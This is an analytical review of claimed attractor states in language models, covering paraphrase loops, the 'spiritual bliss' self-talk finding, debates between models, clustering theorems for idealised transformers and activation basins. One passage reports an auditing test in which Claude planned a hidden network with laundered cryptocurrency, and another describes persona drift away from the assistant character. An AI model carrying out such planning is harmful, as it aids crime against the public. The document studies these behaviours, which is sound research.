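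In the extended runs at 2,000 tokens, the share that "persisted" rose from 31 per cent at step 29 to 46 per cent at step 79. The share can rise because the measure uses only a run's cluster just after the push and its cluster at the final step, so a run that leaves and later returns counts as having persisted. If a run had to stay in its cluster throughout to count, the share could not rise. A better measure of how long a state lasts would record when each run first leaves it.

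### What the clusters leave uncertain

Kaplanski, the study's only author, took all the dose measurements on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A partial rerun on GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model, reproduced the broad differences between the loops but did not include the detailed dose experiment. All the texts were in English.

A more basic difficulty is that K-means, the method used to produce the clusters, returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data fall into natural groups. With 4 clusters instead of 12, strict persistence at 400 tokens under limited memory is 10 per cent instead of 16. It is 39.5 per cent with a method that finds dense regions and sets the number of clusters automatically, and 27 per cent when the original 12-cluster method is applied to only the model's latest output. All of these rates are below one half, but the highest is about four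 times the lowest, and nothing in the data identifies one of them as the true rate.

For the continuation loop, the method that looks for dense regions finds only one or two large groups, whereas K-means produces 12. Kaplanski acknowledges that some switches may therefore be movements within a single large basin. If there is only one basin, the 35 per cent floor and the 67 per cent switching rate both describe runs moving within it, and no push moved a run across a boundary.

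## Two chatbots left to talk to each other

When two chatbots talk to each other, the state is the whole transcript, plus each model's instructions and whose turn it is. No state can repeat before the context window is full, because the transcript grows with every turn. An attractor in a chat can therefore only involve some feature of the recent turns, such as their subject or style, and any claim to have found an attractor depends on how that feature is measured.

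### The "spiritual bliss" finding

The best-known claim comes from a system card, a report of test results, that Anthropic published in May 2025 for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them openings such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, in increasingly spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, messages made of emoji, or "silence" as blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without training intended to produce it.

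The chatbots reached the first stage, talk about consciousness, in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, but retellings tend to attach that figure to the last stage, bliss. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100 per cent of conversations reach bliss, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts the share above 90 per cent. Anthropic said that "most" conversations had reached cosmic themes by turn 30.

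Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Some averages are misleading. The spiral emoji, for example, averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total. The counts also cover whole conversations, so they don't measure how many ended in bliss.

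Conversations that began on other subjects are better evidence for an attractor. In automated tests where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a hidden network with laundered cryptocurrency and ended with Buddhist terms and a remark about a gateless gate. According to the summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kyle Fish, who worked on these tests at Anthropic, the state also arose from conversations that started out adversarial.

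So conversations do converge on the bliss state from varied starts, at least sometimes. The other 87 per cent may have been in different basins, or still moving towards the bliss state when the test stopped, or kept from drifting by the task. We can't tell which from the 13 per cent figure alone.

When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they had not reached the spiritual stage. The bliss state therefore depends on a rule that keeps the models talking after they would have stopped. The paraphrase loops in the previous section also depended on the rule they ran under as much as on the model.

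### What later Claude models do

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, starting from variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

The bliss ending appeared in 32 per cent of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1, but in none between copies of models from the 4.5 generation onward. Most conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 (66 per cent) and Opus 4.6 (57 per cent) ended with an exchange of single emoji. For Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. In one example, the two copies took turns promising to let the other have the last word.

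The subjects changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 per cent of those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview most often discussed its uncertainty about its own experience, and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. Emoji use ranged from 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

In all these endings, the models seem to run out of things to say but have to continue anyway. Anthropic observed that some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns, then either signalled that the conversation should end or drifted into loops. If the models are running out of things to say, bliss, emoji and endless goodbyes may be different ways of filling turns after a conversation is effectively over. Pairs would then fairly reliably end in some kind of repetition,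 but its content would depend on training details that change with every release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no section on self-interactions in its table of contents.

### Other companies' models

In February 2026, another group of researchers tested self-talk in models from several companies. They told each model that it was a helpful assistant, gave two copies of it one of five openings (for example, "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"), and let the copies talk for 30 turns.

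Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the five openings, but the endings differed between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed procedures and then kept revising them. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, increasingly used invented words and pseudo-physics. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed their self-awareness, said goodbye and exchanged empty messages, until one remarked that even the silence had become a running joke.

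When two copies of GPT-5.2 were told at the start to talk about climbing, they discussed why grades differ between gyms, polished a sentence about it, and ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. The researchers counted this as the same sort of ending, but it could also be a different one, since a slogan about climbing grades hardly counts as a procedure.

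They also tested OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints, so they could see how self-talk changes as a model learns to be an assistant. Early in fine-tuning on example answers, the copies repeated safety policies with ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000 of that stage, every run got stuck in word-for-word repetition. After the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the conversations became varied and included programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of five runs had turned into calm, meditative one-liners. Conversations between copies of the finished OLMo models covered a variety of subjects and had no single endpoint, though some fell into farewell loops.

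The researchers described the step-6,000 loops as 2-cycles. But in the example they printed, both speakers repeat the same paragraph, so it is a frozen text. Another fine-tuning run produced a real 2-cycle, in which one copy kept denying that it had personal desires and the other kept thanking it for its understanding.

With only five runs per checkpoint, a trend is hard to tell from luck. If a model ended in meditative one-liners half the time, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing that ending in at least four of the five runs.

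One reader thought the openings had a hippie-ish tone that might invite spiritual answers, and suggested trying a clinical one. The researcher who replied pointed to the climbing conversations and expected the endpoints to depend somewhat on the prompts, but not much. Another reader noticed that the copies of Opus 4.5 wrote from the start as if they knew they were two AIs, which suggests that their instructions differed from those reported.

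The same reader questioned a supposed endpoint in which Opus 4.5 claimed to have been human all along. The message began with a marker that Claude models associate with the user's turn, so the model may have mixed up the speakers' roles. The researcher had seen this ending only once.

Readers' attempts with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suggest more than one basin. One reader ran about 30 conversations from open-ended prompts and mostly got repeated bullet points about technology. Another reported that 4o very rarely develops a mystical "spiral" persona in a test set-up, but that once the persona is present, the conversation reliably ends in solemn, ornate exchanges about stillness. If both reports are right, the endpoint depends on how the conversation starts, and there should be a boundary between starts that lead to one ending and starts that lead to the other. Nobody in the discussion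 had looked for that boundary.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping made more systematic measurements. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Each run began with a neutral statement, and one model was told to support a position and the other to oppose it. In self-play both debaters were copies of one model, and in mixed play they were different models. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

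Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remainder reflected the model's manner more than the subject. In self-play, the models' responses began close together and moved apart over the debate, and each model's final responses fell in a separate region. They call these regions "attractor-like basins".

Their main statistic for separation can't support that description. Let W(A) be the spread of model A's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their own centre. Let D(A,B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The separation score of A is

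S(A) = D(A,B) / W(A),

where B is whichever other model gives the smallest D. Ko and Geiping report that S is above 1 for every model, and take this to mean that the nearest rival lies farther away than the model's own spread.

But an endpoint is its cluster's centre plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero, so for any two clusters

D(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + c²,

where c is the distance between the centres. It follows that

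S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + c²) / W(A),

which can never be below 1, whatever the data. Two identical clusters, lying exactly on top of each other, would score 2.

The published numbers match the algebra. Ko and Geiping also report a second score, which uses distances to A's centre instead of to A's individual endpoints. By the formula above, it should be exactly 1 lower, and it is for all eight models, for example 3.08 against 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can also calculate c² from the scores and spreads, and the result should be the same whichever model's score we use. For Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, both scores give 0.078.

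Four of the eight models score below 2: Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of them, the closest model by this measure is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are much more tightly packed, and a small W(B) lowers the score. A score below 2 therefore does not mean that they overlap more than identical clusters would.

### What the debate data do support

The models' centres differ. The squared distance between the centres of Grok and Gemini Flash is about 0.10, while chance variation in two averages over 20 topics would produce only about 0.02. The broad pattern also held with a different embedding model.

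It is less clear how far the regions overlap. The variance between the models' centres is larger than the spread within a model for only three of the eight. Ko and Geiping also computed silhouette scores on a two-dimensional projection of the endpoints. These scores run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when groups overlap. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is tiny but far above what random labels gave. Grouping by topic gave −0.032. They read this as evidence that the model matters more than the topic, but they had already subtracted each topic's average, which removes most of the grouping by topic. A more direct test would measure how often one can guess the model from an endpoint on a topic held back from the analysis.

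Separate regions are also not enough to show attractors, since conversations can end up in different places without anything holding them there. An attractor should pull conversations on different topics together. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank to about 60 per cent of its starting value for Gemini Flash, 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 87 per cent for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it more than doubled in debates of only ten turns. A broad attractor could still exist, since conversations that all start near one point can spread out to fill it. Showing convergence would require starting points more varied than the endpoints.

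Two further checks are more useful. When Ko and Geiping gave both copies the neutral role of "discussant", the models still separated into different regions, so the assigned conflict did not create the pattern. When they repeated some debates with three seeds, the runs ended in similar regions, so sampling alone doesn't scatter them. They judged both results from plots and did not disturb a conversation in either check.

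### Which model pulls which

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moves from its self-play endpoint toward its partner's. The measure, α, is 0 if the model makes no progress and 1 if it goes the whole way. Average α ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. They call the difference between two partners' α values dominance. Haiku dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51 and Gemini Flash by 0.48.

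Chance can produce some of this pull. Suppose a model's self-play endpoint on one topic happens to fall unusually far from its partner's. A second run would probably end closer even if the partner had no influence, and α would count the difference as movement toward the partner. Models whose endpoints vary a lot from run to run will therefore look malleable.

This could explain the result that Gemini Flash dominates Grok by 0.33. Grok's endpoints are over four times as spread out as Gemini's, and the two models ended 1.3 per cent farther apart in mixed play than in self-play. Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash is more convincing. Haiku's endpoints are also about four times as spread out as Gemini's, so chance would have favoured Gemini.

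Across 17 pairings, the two models' final responses were on average 23.6 per cent closer in mixed play than in self-play. Part of this difference must come from how the comparison is made, because the models in mixed play reply to each other in the same conversation, while the self-play responses come from separate conversations that may have moved to different parts of the topic.

The clearest evidence of influence is in what the models wrote. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every turn for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Its partners also did this more with Haiku than in self-play. Haiku ended up talking about the conversation both in these debates and in Anthropic's free conversations, though the two had different openings and instructions.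 This is some evidence of convergence from varied starts, for one model and one trait.

The models' opinions followed a different pattern. When Ko and Geiping asked the debaters for their views after each turn, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, but Grok kept its strong position even in debates where its responses had become similar to its partner's. So these regions, whatever they are, have more to do with how a model talks than with its opinions.

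### Why the conversations end where they do

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed in 2025 that small biases accumulate. As Ko and Geiping summarise the idea, each copy reflects a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds. If each turn strengthened a tendency by 10 per cent, it would double in about seven turns and grow seventeenfold in thirty. This would explain why conversations that end at turn seven don't reach bliss.

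Pure amplification would also make a conversation that starts gloomy or hostile become more so, just as the toy map in the first section went to −1 from a slightly negative start. But conversations with adversarial openings have reportedly ended in bliss, which counts against pure amplification and fits better with a steady lean in one direction that accumulates whatever the start. Ko and Geiping's debates also suggest such a lean. Although the models were told to take opposite sides, their agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1.

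Other accounts emphasize the conversation. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the two Claudes as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". This is compatible with Alexander's account, which needs a loop for amplification, but it adds the prediction that a partner who does not respond in kind should prevent the ending. One could test this by replacing one copy's turns with neutral, scripted text.

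Transcripts from the February experiments suggest that conversations between different models are less repetitive than a model's conversations with itself. A reader compressed the transcript files, which shrink more when the text is more repetitive. Conversations between different models shrank by a factor of three to four, and self-talk by the leading models mostly by a factor of nine to fifteen. This evidence is weak because the factor also depends on how much text a file holds.

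Opus 4's behavior is some evidence against the idea that, with no user steering, the models simply move toward what they prefer. If they did, the same preferences should show up when a model chooses between tasks, but Opus 4 showed no consistent preference for any topic when Anthropic had it choose between pairs of tasks. A model that could leave should also stay for the part it likes, but Opus 4 left before the conversation turned blissful when it was able to end it.

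When researchers showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it responded with wonder and wrote that such conversations should continue. But a model that tends to write enthusiastically about consciousness would probably write the same way about those transcripts. Anthropic leaves open whether the differences between models are personalities or only trained stylistic habits.

The researcher who ran the February experiments suspected that the models were returning to base-model habits. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant, and it tends to repeat itself. Self-talk is unlike anything in assistant training, so it might weaken the assistant's manner and let the base model's habits return. If so, endings should look most like base-model text early in assistant training, and models with the same base should share them. The OLMo runs partly fit this explanation,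 since their early loops were the crudest. But the copies mostly repeated assistant talk, such as offers of help, and the meditative endings became common late in reinforcement learning.

That late change fits an opposite idea Ko and Geiping mention, that without a human partner the model settles into the mode its training reinforced most.

None of these studies ran a push-and-return test, which would help to separate these accounts. The closest attempt instructed GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, number its versions, write code or do anything else typical of its usual ending. The conversation began with busy but unsatisfying days, and by turn 22 one copy was offering the other a branching decision procedure. The tendency is evidently strong. But the instructions were present throughout, so they changed the rule governing the conversation rather than disturbing a settled state. When the researchers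 combined the same prohibitions with an instruction to talk about climbing, three runs stayed on climbing, although the copies analysed their falls like engineers.

One conversation did include a disturbance from one of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok had invented a colour and were performing rituals in its honour when Sonnet objected that they were only reworking their own outputs. Grok agreed, in the language of the ritual, and they carried on into symbols and silence. This was a single run, and both models still had the earlier text in their context.

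A proper test would let a conversation settle and then insert one unrelated turn, such as a request to fix some code. As in the text-loop experiments, copies of the conversation continued without that turn would show how much variation arises by chance. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the earlier spiritual turns deleted, so that the models can't simply resume the topic from the transcript.

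### Drift measured inside the model

All the measurements so far concern text. Researchers have also looked inside models for persona drift, a chatbot's gradual departure from the character its developer trained it to have. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found such drift within eight rounds of self-chat in Meta's Llama 2 70B.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model is behaving as an assistant. Characters such as an evaluator or a librarian lie toward one end, and characters such as a ghost lie toward the other. Each turn of a conversation can be scored by its position along this direction. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, models drift along the axis in long conversations, particularly when they are asked to reflect on themselves or the user is emotionally vulnerable.

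Two copies of Claude discussing their own consciousness are reflecting on themselves. Lu and colleagues also found that pushing the activations far from the assistant end often produced a mystical, theatrical style, much like the late stages of the bliss conversations. Loss of the assistant character is therefore plausibly part of the explanation. The case would be stronger with activation readings from self-talk, both in a model that ends in bliss and in one that ends in polite goodbyes.

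The axis measures drift, which can occur without an attractor at either end. Lu and colleagues stabilised a model's behaviour by confining its activations to a normal range along the axis. This shows that position on the axis affects behaviour, but the experimenters were holding the model in place. If the assistant character were an attractor, a model pushed away from it for one turn should return without intervention.

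## Theorems about idealised transformers

Nobody can solve the equations of a full language model on paper, so the evidence about text loops and conversations came from running models. Mathematicians have simplified the transformer enough to partly solve its equations, and have proved that the simplified version has an attractor. The trajectory in these proofs is a single pass through the layers.

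### Tokens as points on a sphere

A transformer layer has two main parts. The attention block mixes information between tokens by adding to each token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The feedforward block then transforms each vector separately. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) keeps the attention block and leaves out the feedforward block. It treats depth as time and each token as a point on a sphere.

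Both ideas have some basis in real models. Each layer adds a change to the vectors it receives, much as a computer program solves a differential equation step by step. The models also rescale vectors to a standard length (normalisation), which places them on a sphere, though one in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

If xᵢ is the vector for token i, the equation for n tokens is

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ),

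with attention weights

wᵢⱼ = e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(β xᵢ·x₁) + … + e^(β xᵢ·xₙ)).

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between tokens i and j, so it is 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite. Each token therefore gives more weight to tokens that point in a similar direction, and β sets how much more. At β = 0 a token weights all tokens equally, and at large β it attends almost only to itself and its close neighbours. Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere.

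In a real model, learned matrices transform the vectors before they enter these formulas. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the value matrix determines what they pass on. Geshkovski and colleagues mostly set all three to the identity matrix in every layer, so the vectors enter the formulas unchanged. Every layer then applies the same rule to the full set of n points, which makes this a textbook dynamical system with those points as its state.

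### The clustering theorem

The main theorem comes from earlier work on synchronisation. In three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and any number of tokens, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two tokens exactly opposite each other, have zero probability under a random start.

The proof uses an energy function, the sum of e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens, which rises along every trajectory and is highest when all the tokens coincide. Every trajectory approaches some resting point, but every resting point other than full collapse has a direction in which the energy still rises. Nearly all trajectories therefore move away from these other points and end in full collapse.

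The collapse is easier to explain when all the tokens start in one half of the sphere. The token nearest the edge of that half can only move inward, because the others all pull it that way, so the group never spreads back out. The collapse is then exponentially fast, and the same argument shows that tokens come back together after a small push separates them.

The set of all collapsed states is therefore an attractor in the full sense, but if a push moves every token to the same new point, the tokens stay there, as in the rodent compass circuit. There is no second attractor for a larger push to reach, because almost every state lies in the basin of this one.

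### Two tokens

With two tokens at an angle θ, each gives the other the weight

w = e^(β cos θ) / (e^β + e^(β cos θ)).

The rest of each token's attention goes to itself and does not move it. The component of the other token's vector perpendicular to its own has length sin θ, so each token moves toward the other at speed w sin θ, and the angle between them shrinks at a rate of 2w sin θ.

At 90 degrees, this rate is about 0.54 radians per unit of time for β = 1 and about 0.013 for β = 5. Sharper attention makes the collapse about forty times slower at this angle because each token attends almost entirely to itself. As the β = 5 tokens get closer, they attend to each other more and speed up. At 30 degrees, they are only about 1.4 times slower than the β = 1 pair.

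Solving the equation for the total time gives:

| β | Rate at 90° | Time from 90° to 60° | Time from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 14.5 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 456 | 465 |

At β = 9, the pair spends 98 per cent of the time on the first 30 degrees and then merges comparatively quickly. If we count one layer as one unit of time, a 40-layer model would finish merging the pair at β = 5 but would move it by less than one degree at β = 9.

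### Clusters that last

With many tokens, nearby tokens merge quickly while distant groups hardly attract each other. The tokens form several tight clusters that stay almost still for a long time before they merge. These clusters are metastable states, and they end even without noise because the attraction between clusters is tiny but never zero.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues proved this for tokens that start in well-separated groups in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024). If α is the largest cosine between tokens in different groups, the groups last for a time that grows at least as fast as e^((1−α)β). For groups at right angles, α = 0, so each extra unit of β multiplies this guaranteed time by about 2.7. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two clusters had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

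Clusters merge abruptly. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the energy in the limit of large β as a staircase, with long flat stretches and a jump each time the two closest clusters merge.

Many tokens scattered at random on a circle rarely satisfy the proof's starting condition, although long-lived clusters also form there in simulations. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, start instead from a nearly uniform spread and show that structure emerges, with a pattern that depends on β. But the clusters in their proof are too loose to meet the first proof's starting condition, so the two results together don't prove the whole process.

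### When tokens can only look back

In the basic equation, every token attends to every other, but chatbots use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) proved that collapse still happens for any fixed query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. The first token attends only to itself, so it never moves, and all the others converge to it.

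They add that this collapse is "seldom observed numerically". In one simulation with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and then barely moved until at least time 500. Because time represents depth, they consider the metastable clusters more important in practice than the final state.

The value matrix matters far more than the query and key matrices. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that tokens end at two opposite points if the value matrix stretches one direction more than all others. If its leading eigenvalue is negative, tokens repel each other and settle into spread-out clouds. Karagodin and colleagues found negative leading eigenvalues in some attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) of ALBERT, a trained model. In *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026)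 studied a simpler form of attention and found that different matrices produce clustering, oscillations or bifurcations. Collapse to a point therefore results partly from choosing the identity matrix.

### Different weights at every layer

Two papers replace the repeated layer with layers whose weights are random and independent, as they are before training. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, randomise all the attention matrices and find that clustering can still arise, though some combinations of dimension, context length and temperature weaken it. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, randomise only the value matrices and find that collapse to one cluster is then no longer guaranteed. Two tokens end up either together or at opposite points, and the dimension and β determine whether they can end up at opposite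 points.

Although these results sound opposed, the tokens lose variety in both cases. When attention is spread evenly, every token receives nearly the same random vector from a layer, and adding the same vector to all of them tends to make them more alike. When attention is sharp, each token mostly receives a transformed copy of itself. Applying the same series of random matrices to two vectors tends to line them up along one axis, pointing in either the same or opposite directions.

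Koubbi and colleagues also conclude that using the same weights at every layer is a principled approximation to a trained transformer, but their theorem doesn't establish this. It assumes that the layers are independent draws from one distribution, and they acknowledge that this is strictly true only before training, because training makes the layers depend on one another.

### Normalisation and feedforward blocks

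The basic equation normalises each vector after attention. GPT and Llama models instead normalise the vectors going into attention and let the running total grow, so each successive layer changes the total's direction less. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) proves that tokens eventually cluster under a range of such schemes, but the speeds differ greatly. In a symmetric case that Rigollet works out, the gap between the tokens' cosine and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t) with normalisation after attention and like 1/t² with normalisation before it. At the slower rate, doubling the depth of a GPT-style model would cut the remaining gap only by a factor of four.

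Feedforward blocks are a more serious omission. Fedorov and colleagues leave them out because they act on each token separately and so add no interaction between tokens. But these blocks can still push tokens apart, or push them all toward a point where attention alone would not have moved them.

Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) proved in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* that a feedforward block can bring almost any starting arrangement of tokens as close as desired to any chosen point. This holds for any attention matrices, provided the block's push exceeds the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. In simulations with random attention matrices, 100 tokens clustered even when the push was weak, but not at the chosen point. The cluster moved there as the push grew stronger.

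Maranzatto and colleagues then compared the two forces in three trained models. The largest possible feedforward push exceeded an upper limit on attention's pull in several early layers of nanoGPT and in some middle and late layers of Pythia-410M. In TinyLlama the push was small in most layers. Both quantities are extremes over all possible vectors, so comparing them doesn't show which force is stronger on real text. They report that further experiments suggest the feedforward block dominates only in small regions.

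### A phase transition in long contexts

One result in this literature meets the first section's requirements for a phase transition, including a size that can grow without limit. In a long context, a token's attention is split between itself and thousands of other tokens. If β stays fixed while n grows, the combined weight on the other tokens dominates, and every token receives roughly the same average. Rigollet therefore lets β grow as γ log n and studies how a single attention layer changes tokens that all start with the same pairwise cosine similarity ρ.

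As n goes to infinity, the cosine between the layer's outputs goes to 1 if γ is below 1/(1−ρ) and stays at ρ if γ is above it. Here γ is the control parameter, the output cosine is the order parameter, and n, the number of tokens, is the system size. For ρ = 0.5, the critical γ is 2. Calculated from the attention weights for finite n, the cosine falls from 0.90 to 0.69 with a thousand tokens, and from 0.96 to 0.61 with a million, as γ goes from 1.8 to 2.2. In the limit, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The change sharpens with n, but so slowly that the curve would be smooth at any context length in use today.

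This calculation is relevant in practice because Rigollet names several long-context systems, including Qwen, that scale attention with log n. But it covers a single layer, so it gives no evidence about an attractor.

### What carries over to a trained model

Rigollet calls the simplified setting a "concrete mathematical playground". It is meant to isolate what attention does to tokens and connect it to problems mathematicians already know how to study, such as the synchronisation of oscillators. The theorists also point to ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. When Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it, more and more pairs of tokens had cosine similarities near 1 as depth increased, and the effect was stronger with 48 layers than with 24.

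Tokens also align, though incompletely, in models with different weights in each layer. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) finds that many but not all tokens align in GPT-2, and *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that tokens generally become more alike with depth in four newer models. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that other tokens gradually align with a nearly motionless first token in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, much as the causal theorem would suggest. Attention may not be the cause, since feedforward blocks can also make tokens alike by adding a shared component to every vector.

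The single-cluster attractor almost certainly does not carry over to real models. It requires unlimited depth and a rule that real layers don't follow, and a model that reached it would make the same prediction at every position, which training penalises heavily. Attention's averaging effect is more likely to carry over, as are the predictions about what slows it, such as sharper attention or GPT-style normalisation. Researchers could test these predictions by training models that differ in only one such factor and comparing how similar each model's token representations are to one another at the same depth.

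It is harder to say whether a trained model's clusters are metastable. In the five-token simulation, the clusters lasted about forty times as long as they took to form. If clusters take 10 layers to form in a 40-layer model, only 30 layers remain, so they can last at most three times as long as they took to form.

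## Basins measured in a model's internal activations

The theorems in the previous section describe simplified layers. In a trained model, researchers can change the activations partway through a forward pass and see how the change affects the output of the remaining layers. Several groups have done this and concluded that activations lie in basins of attraction.

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described the standard example of a network with basins. His network has many units, each either +1 or −1, and it stores patterns in the connections between them. For a single stored pattern p, the connection between units i and j is pᵢpⱼ. Each unit adds up the states of the others, weighted by these connections, and takes the sign of the total. The network repeats this until no unit changes.

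Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern, and we start it from that pattern with 20 units flipped. In each unit's total input, about 80 terms favour the stored value and about 20 oppose it, so the network restores the pattern. If we flip 60 units instead, the opposing terms outnumber the others and the network ends at the pattern's mirror image, with every unit flipped. The boundary between the two basins is at 50 flipped units. A network that stores several patterns has a basin for each, but at about 14 patterns per 100 units the patterns interfere so much that retrieval fails.

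A Hopfield network applies the same rule repeatedly until its state stops changing, whereas a pass through Llama 3.1 8B, the model many of these studies use, ends after 32 different layers. Even if one layer would leave an activation unchanged, the next may change it, so there is no fixed point in the strict sense.

Experimenters can still test for two weaker properties over a stretch of layers. The first is contraction, where activations that start close together end up closer together. The second is return, where activations that an experimenter has changed move back toward the values they would have had without the change.

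### Plateaus between two prompts

The idea grew out of a finding by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. Rotating an early GPT-2 activation in random directions barely changed the model's output until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau, and found none when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

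Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined the region between two plateaus using pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". They blended the first prompt's activation after the first layer into the second's in 50 steps and ran the rest of the model on each blend. The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there.

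In untrained models the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the blend. The jump became steeper with training and with model size, up to 7 billion weights. Google's Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) followed the blends through GPT-2 Large layer by layer. The blends started evenly spaced and gradually gathered around the two original prompts. Fixing the output of the feedforward blocks at the same value for every blend removed the plateaus, but doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. So this gathering has a different source from the clustering in the theorems, where attention draws different tokens together.

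Two basins with a boundary between them would produce this pattern, but the layers may only be stretching the space between the regions, not contracting each one. Shinkle and Heimersheim measure a blend's distance from prompt A as a share of its distances from A and B combined, and that share can fall even as the blend moves away from A. For example, a blend that starts 3 units from A and 7 from B has a share of 0.3. If it ends 10 units from A and 90 from B, its share is 0.1.

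Whether the gap between two vectors shrinks in absolute terms or only relative to their length matters more for the definition of contraction than for the model's computation. Llama and GPT-2 normalise each block's input, so a gap that stays the same while the vectors grow has less and less effect on later layers. It is reasonable to call this contraction, provided it is explicitly described as relative.

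A reader of the 2024 post objected that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly, because slightly different inputs usually require the same output. This seems to explain why training would produce plateaus, but not how the layers produce them.

### The circular probe

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) makes the fullest case for basins. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

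Their probe is a circle of activations. Let x be an activation, |x| its length, x̂ the same vector scaled to length 1, and u another vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The points on the circle are

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

At θ = 0° the point is x, and at θ = 180° it is −x. All the points have the same length, so any difference in how the layers transform them must come from their direction. Running every point through f, a block of one or more layers, gives a closed curve f(γ(θ)).

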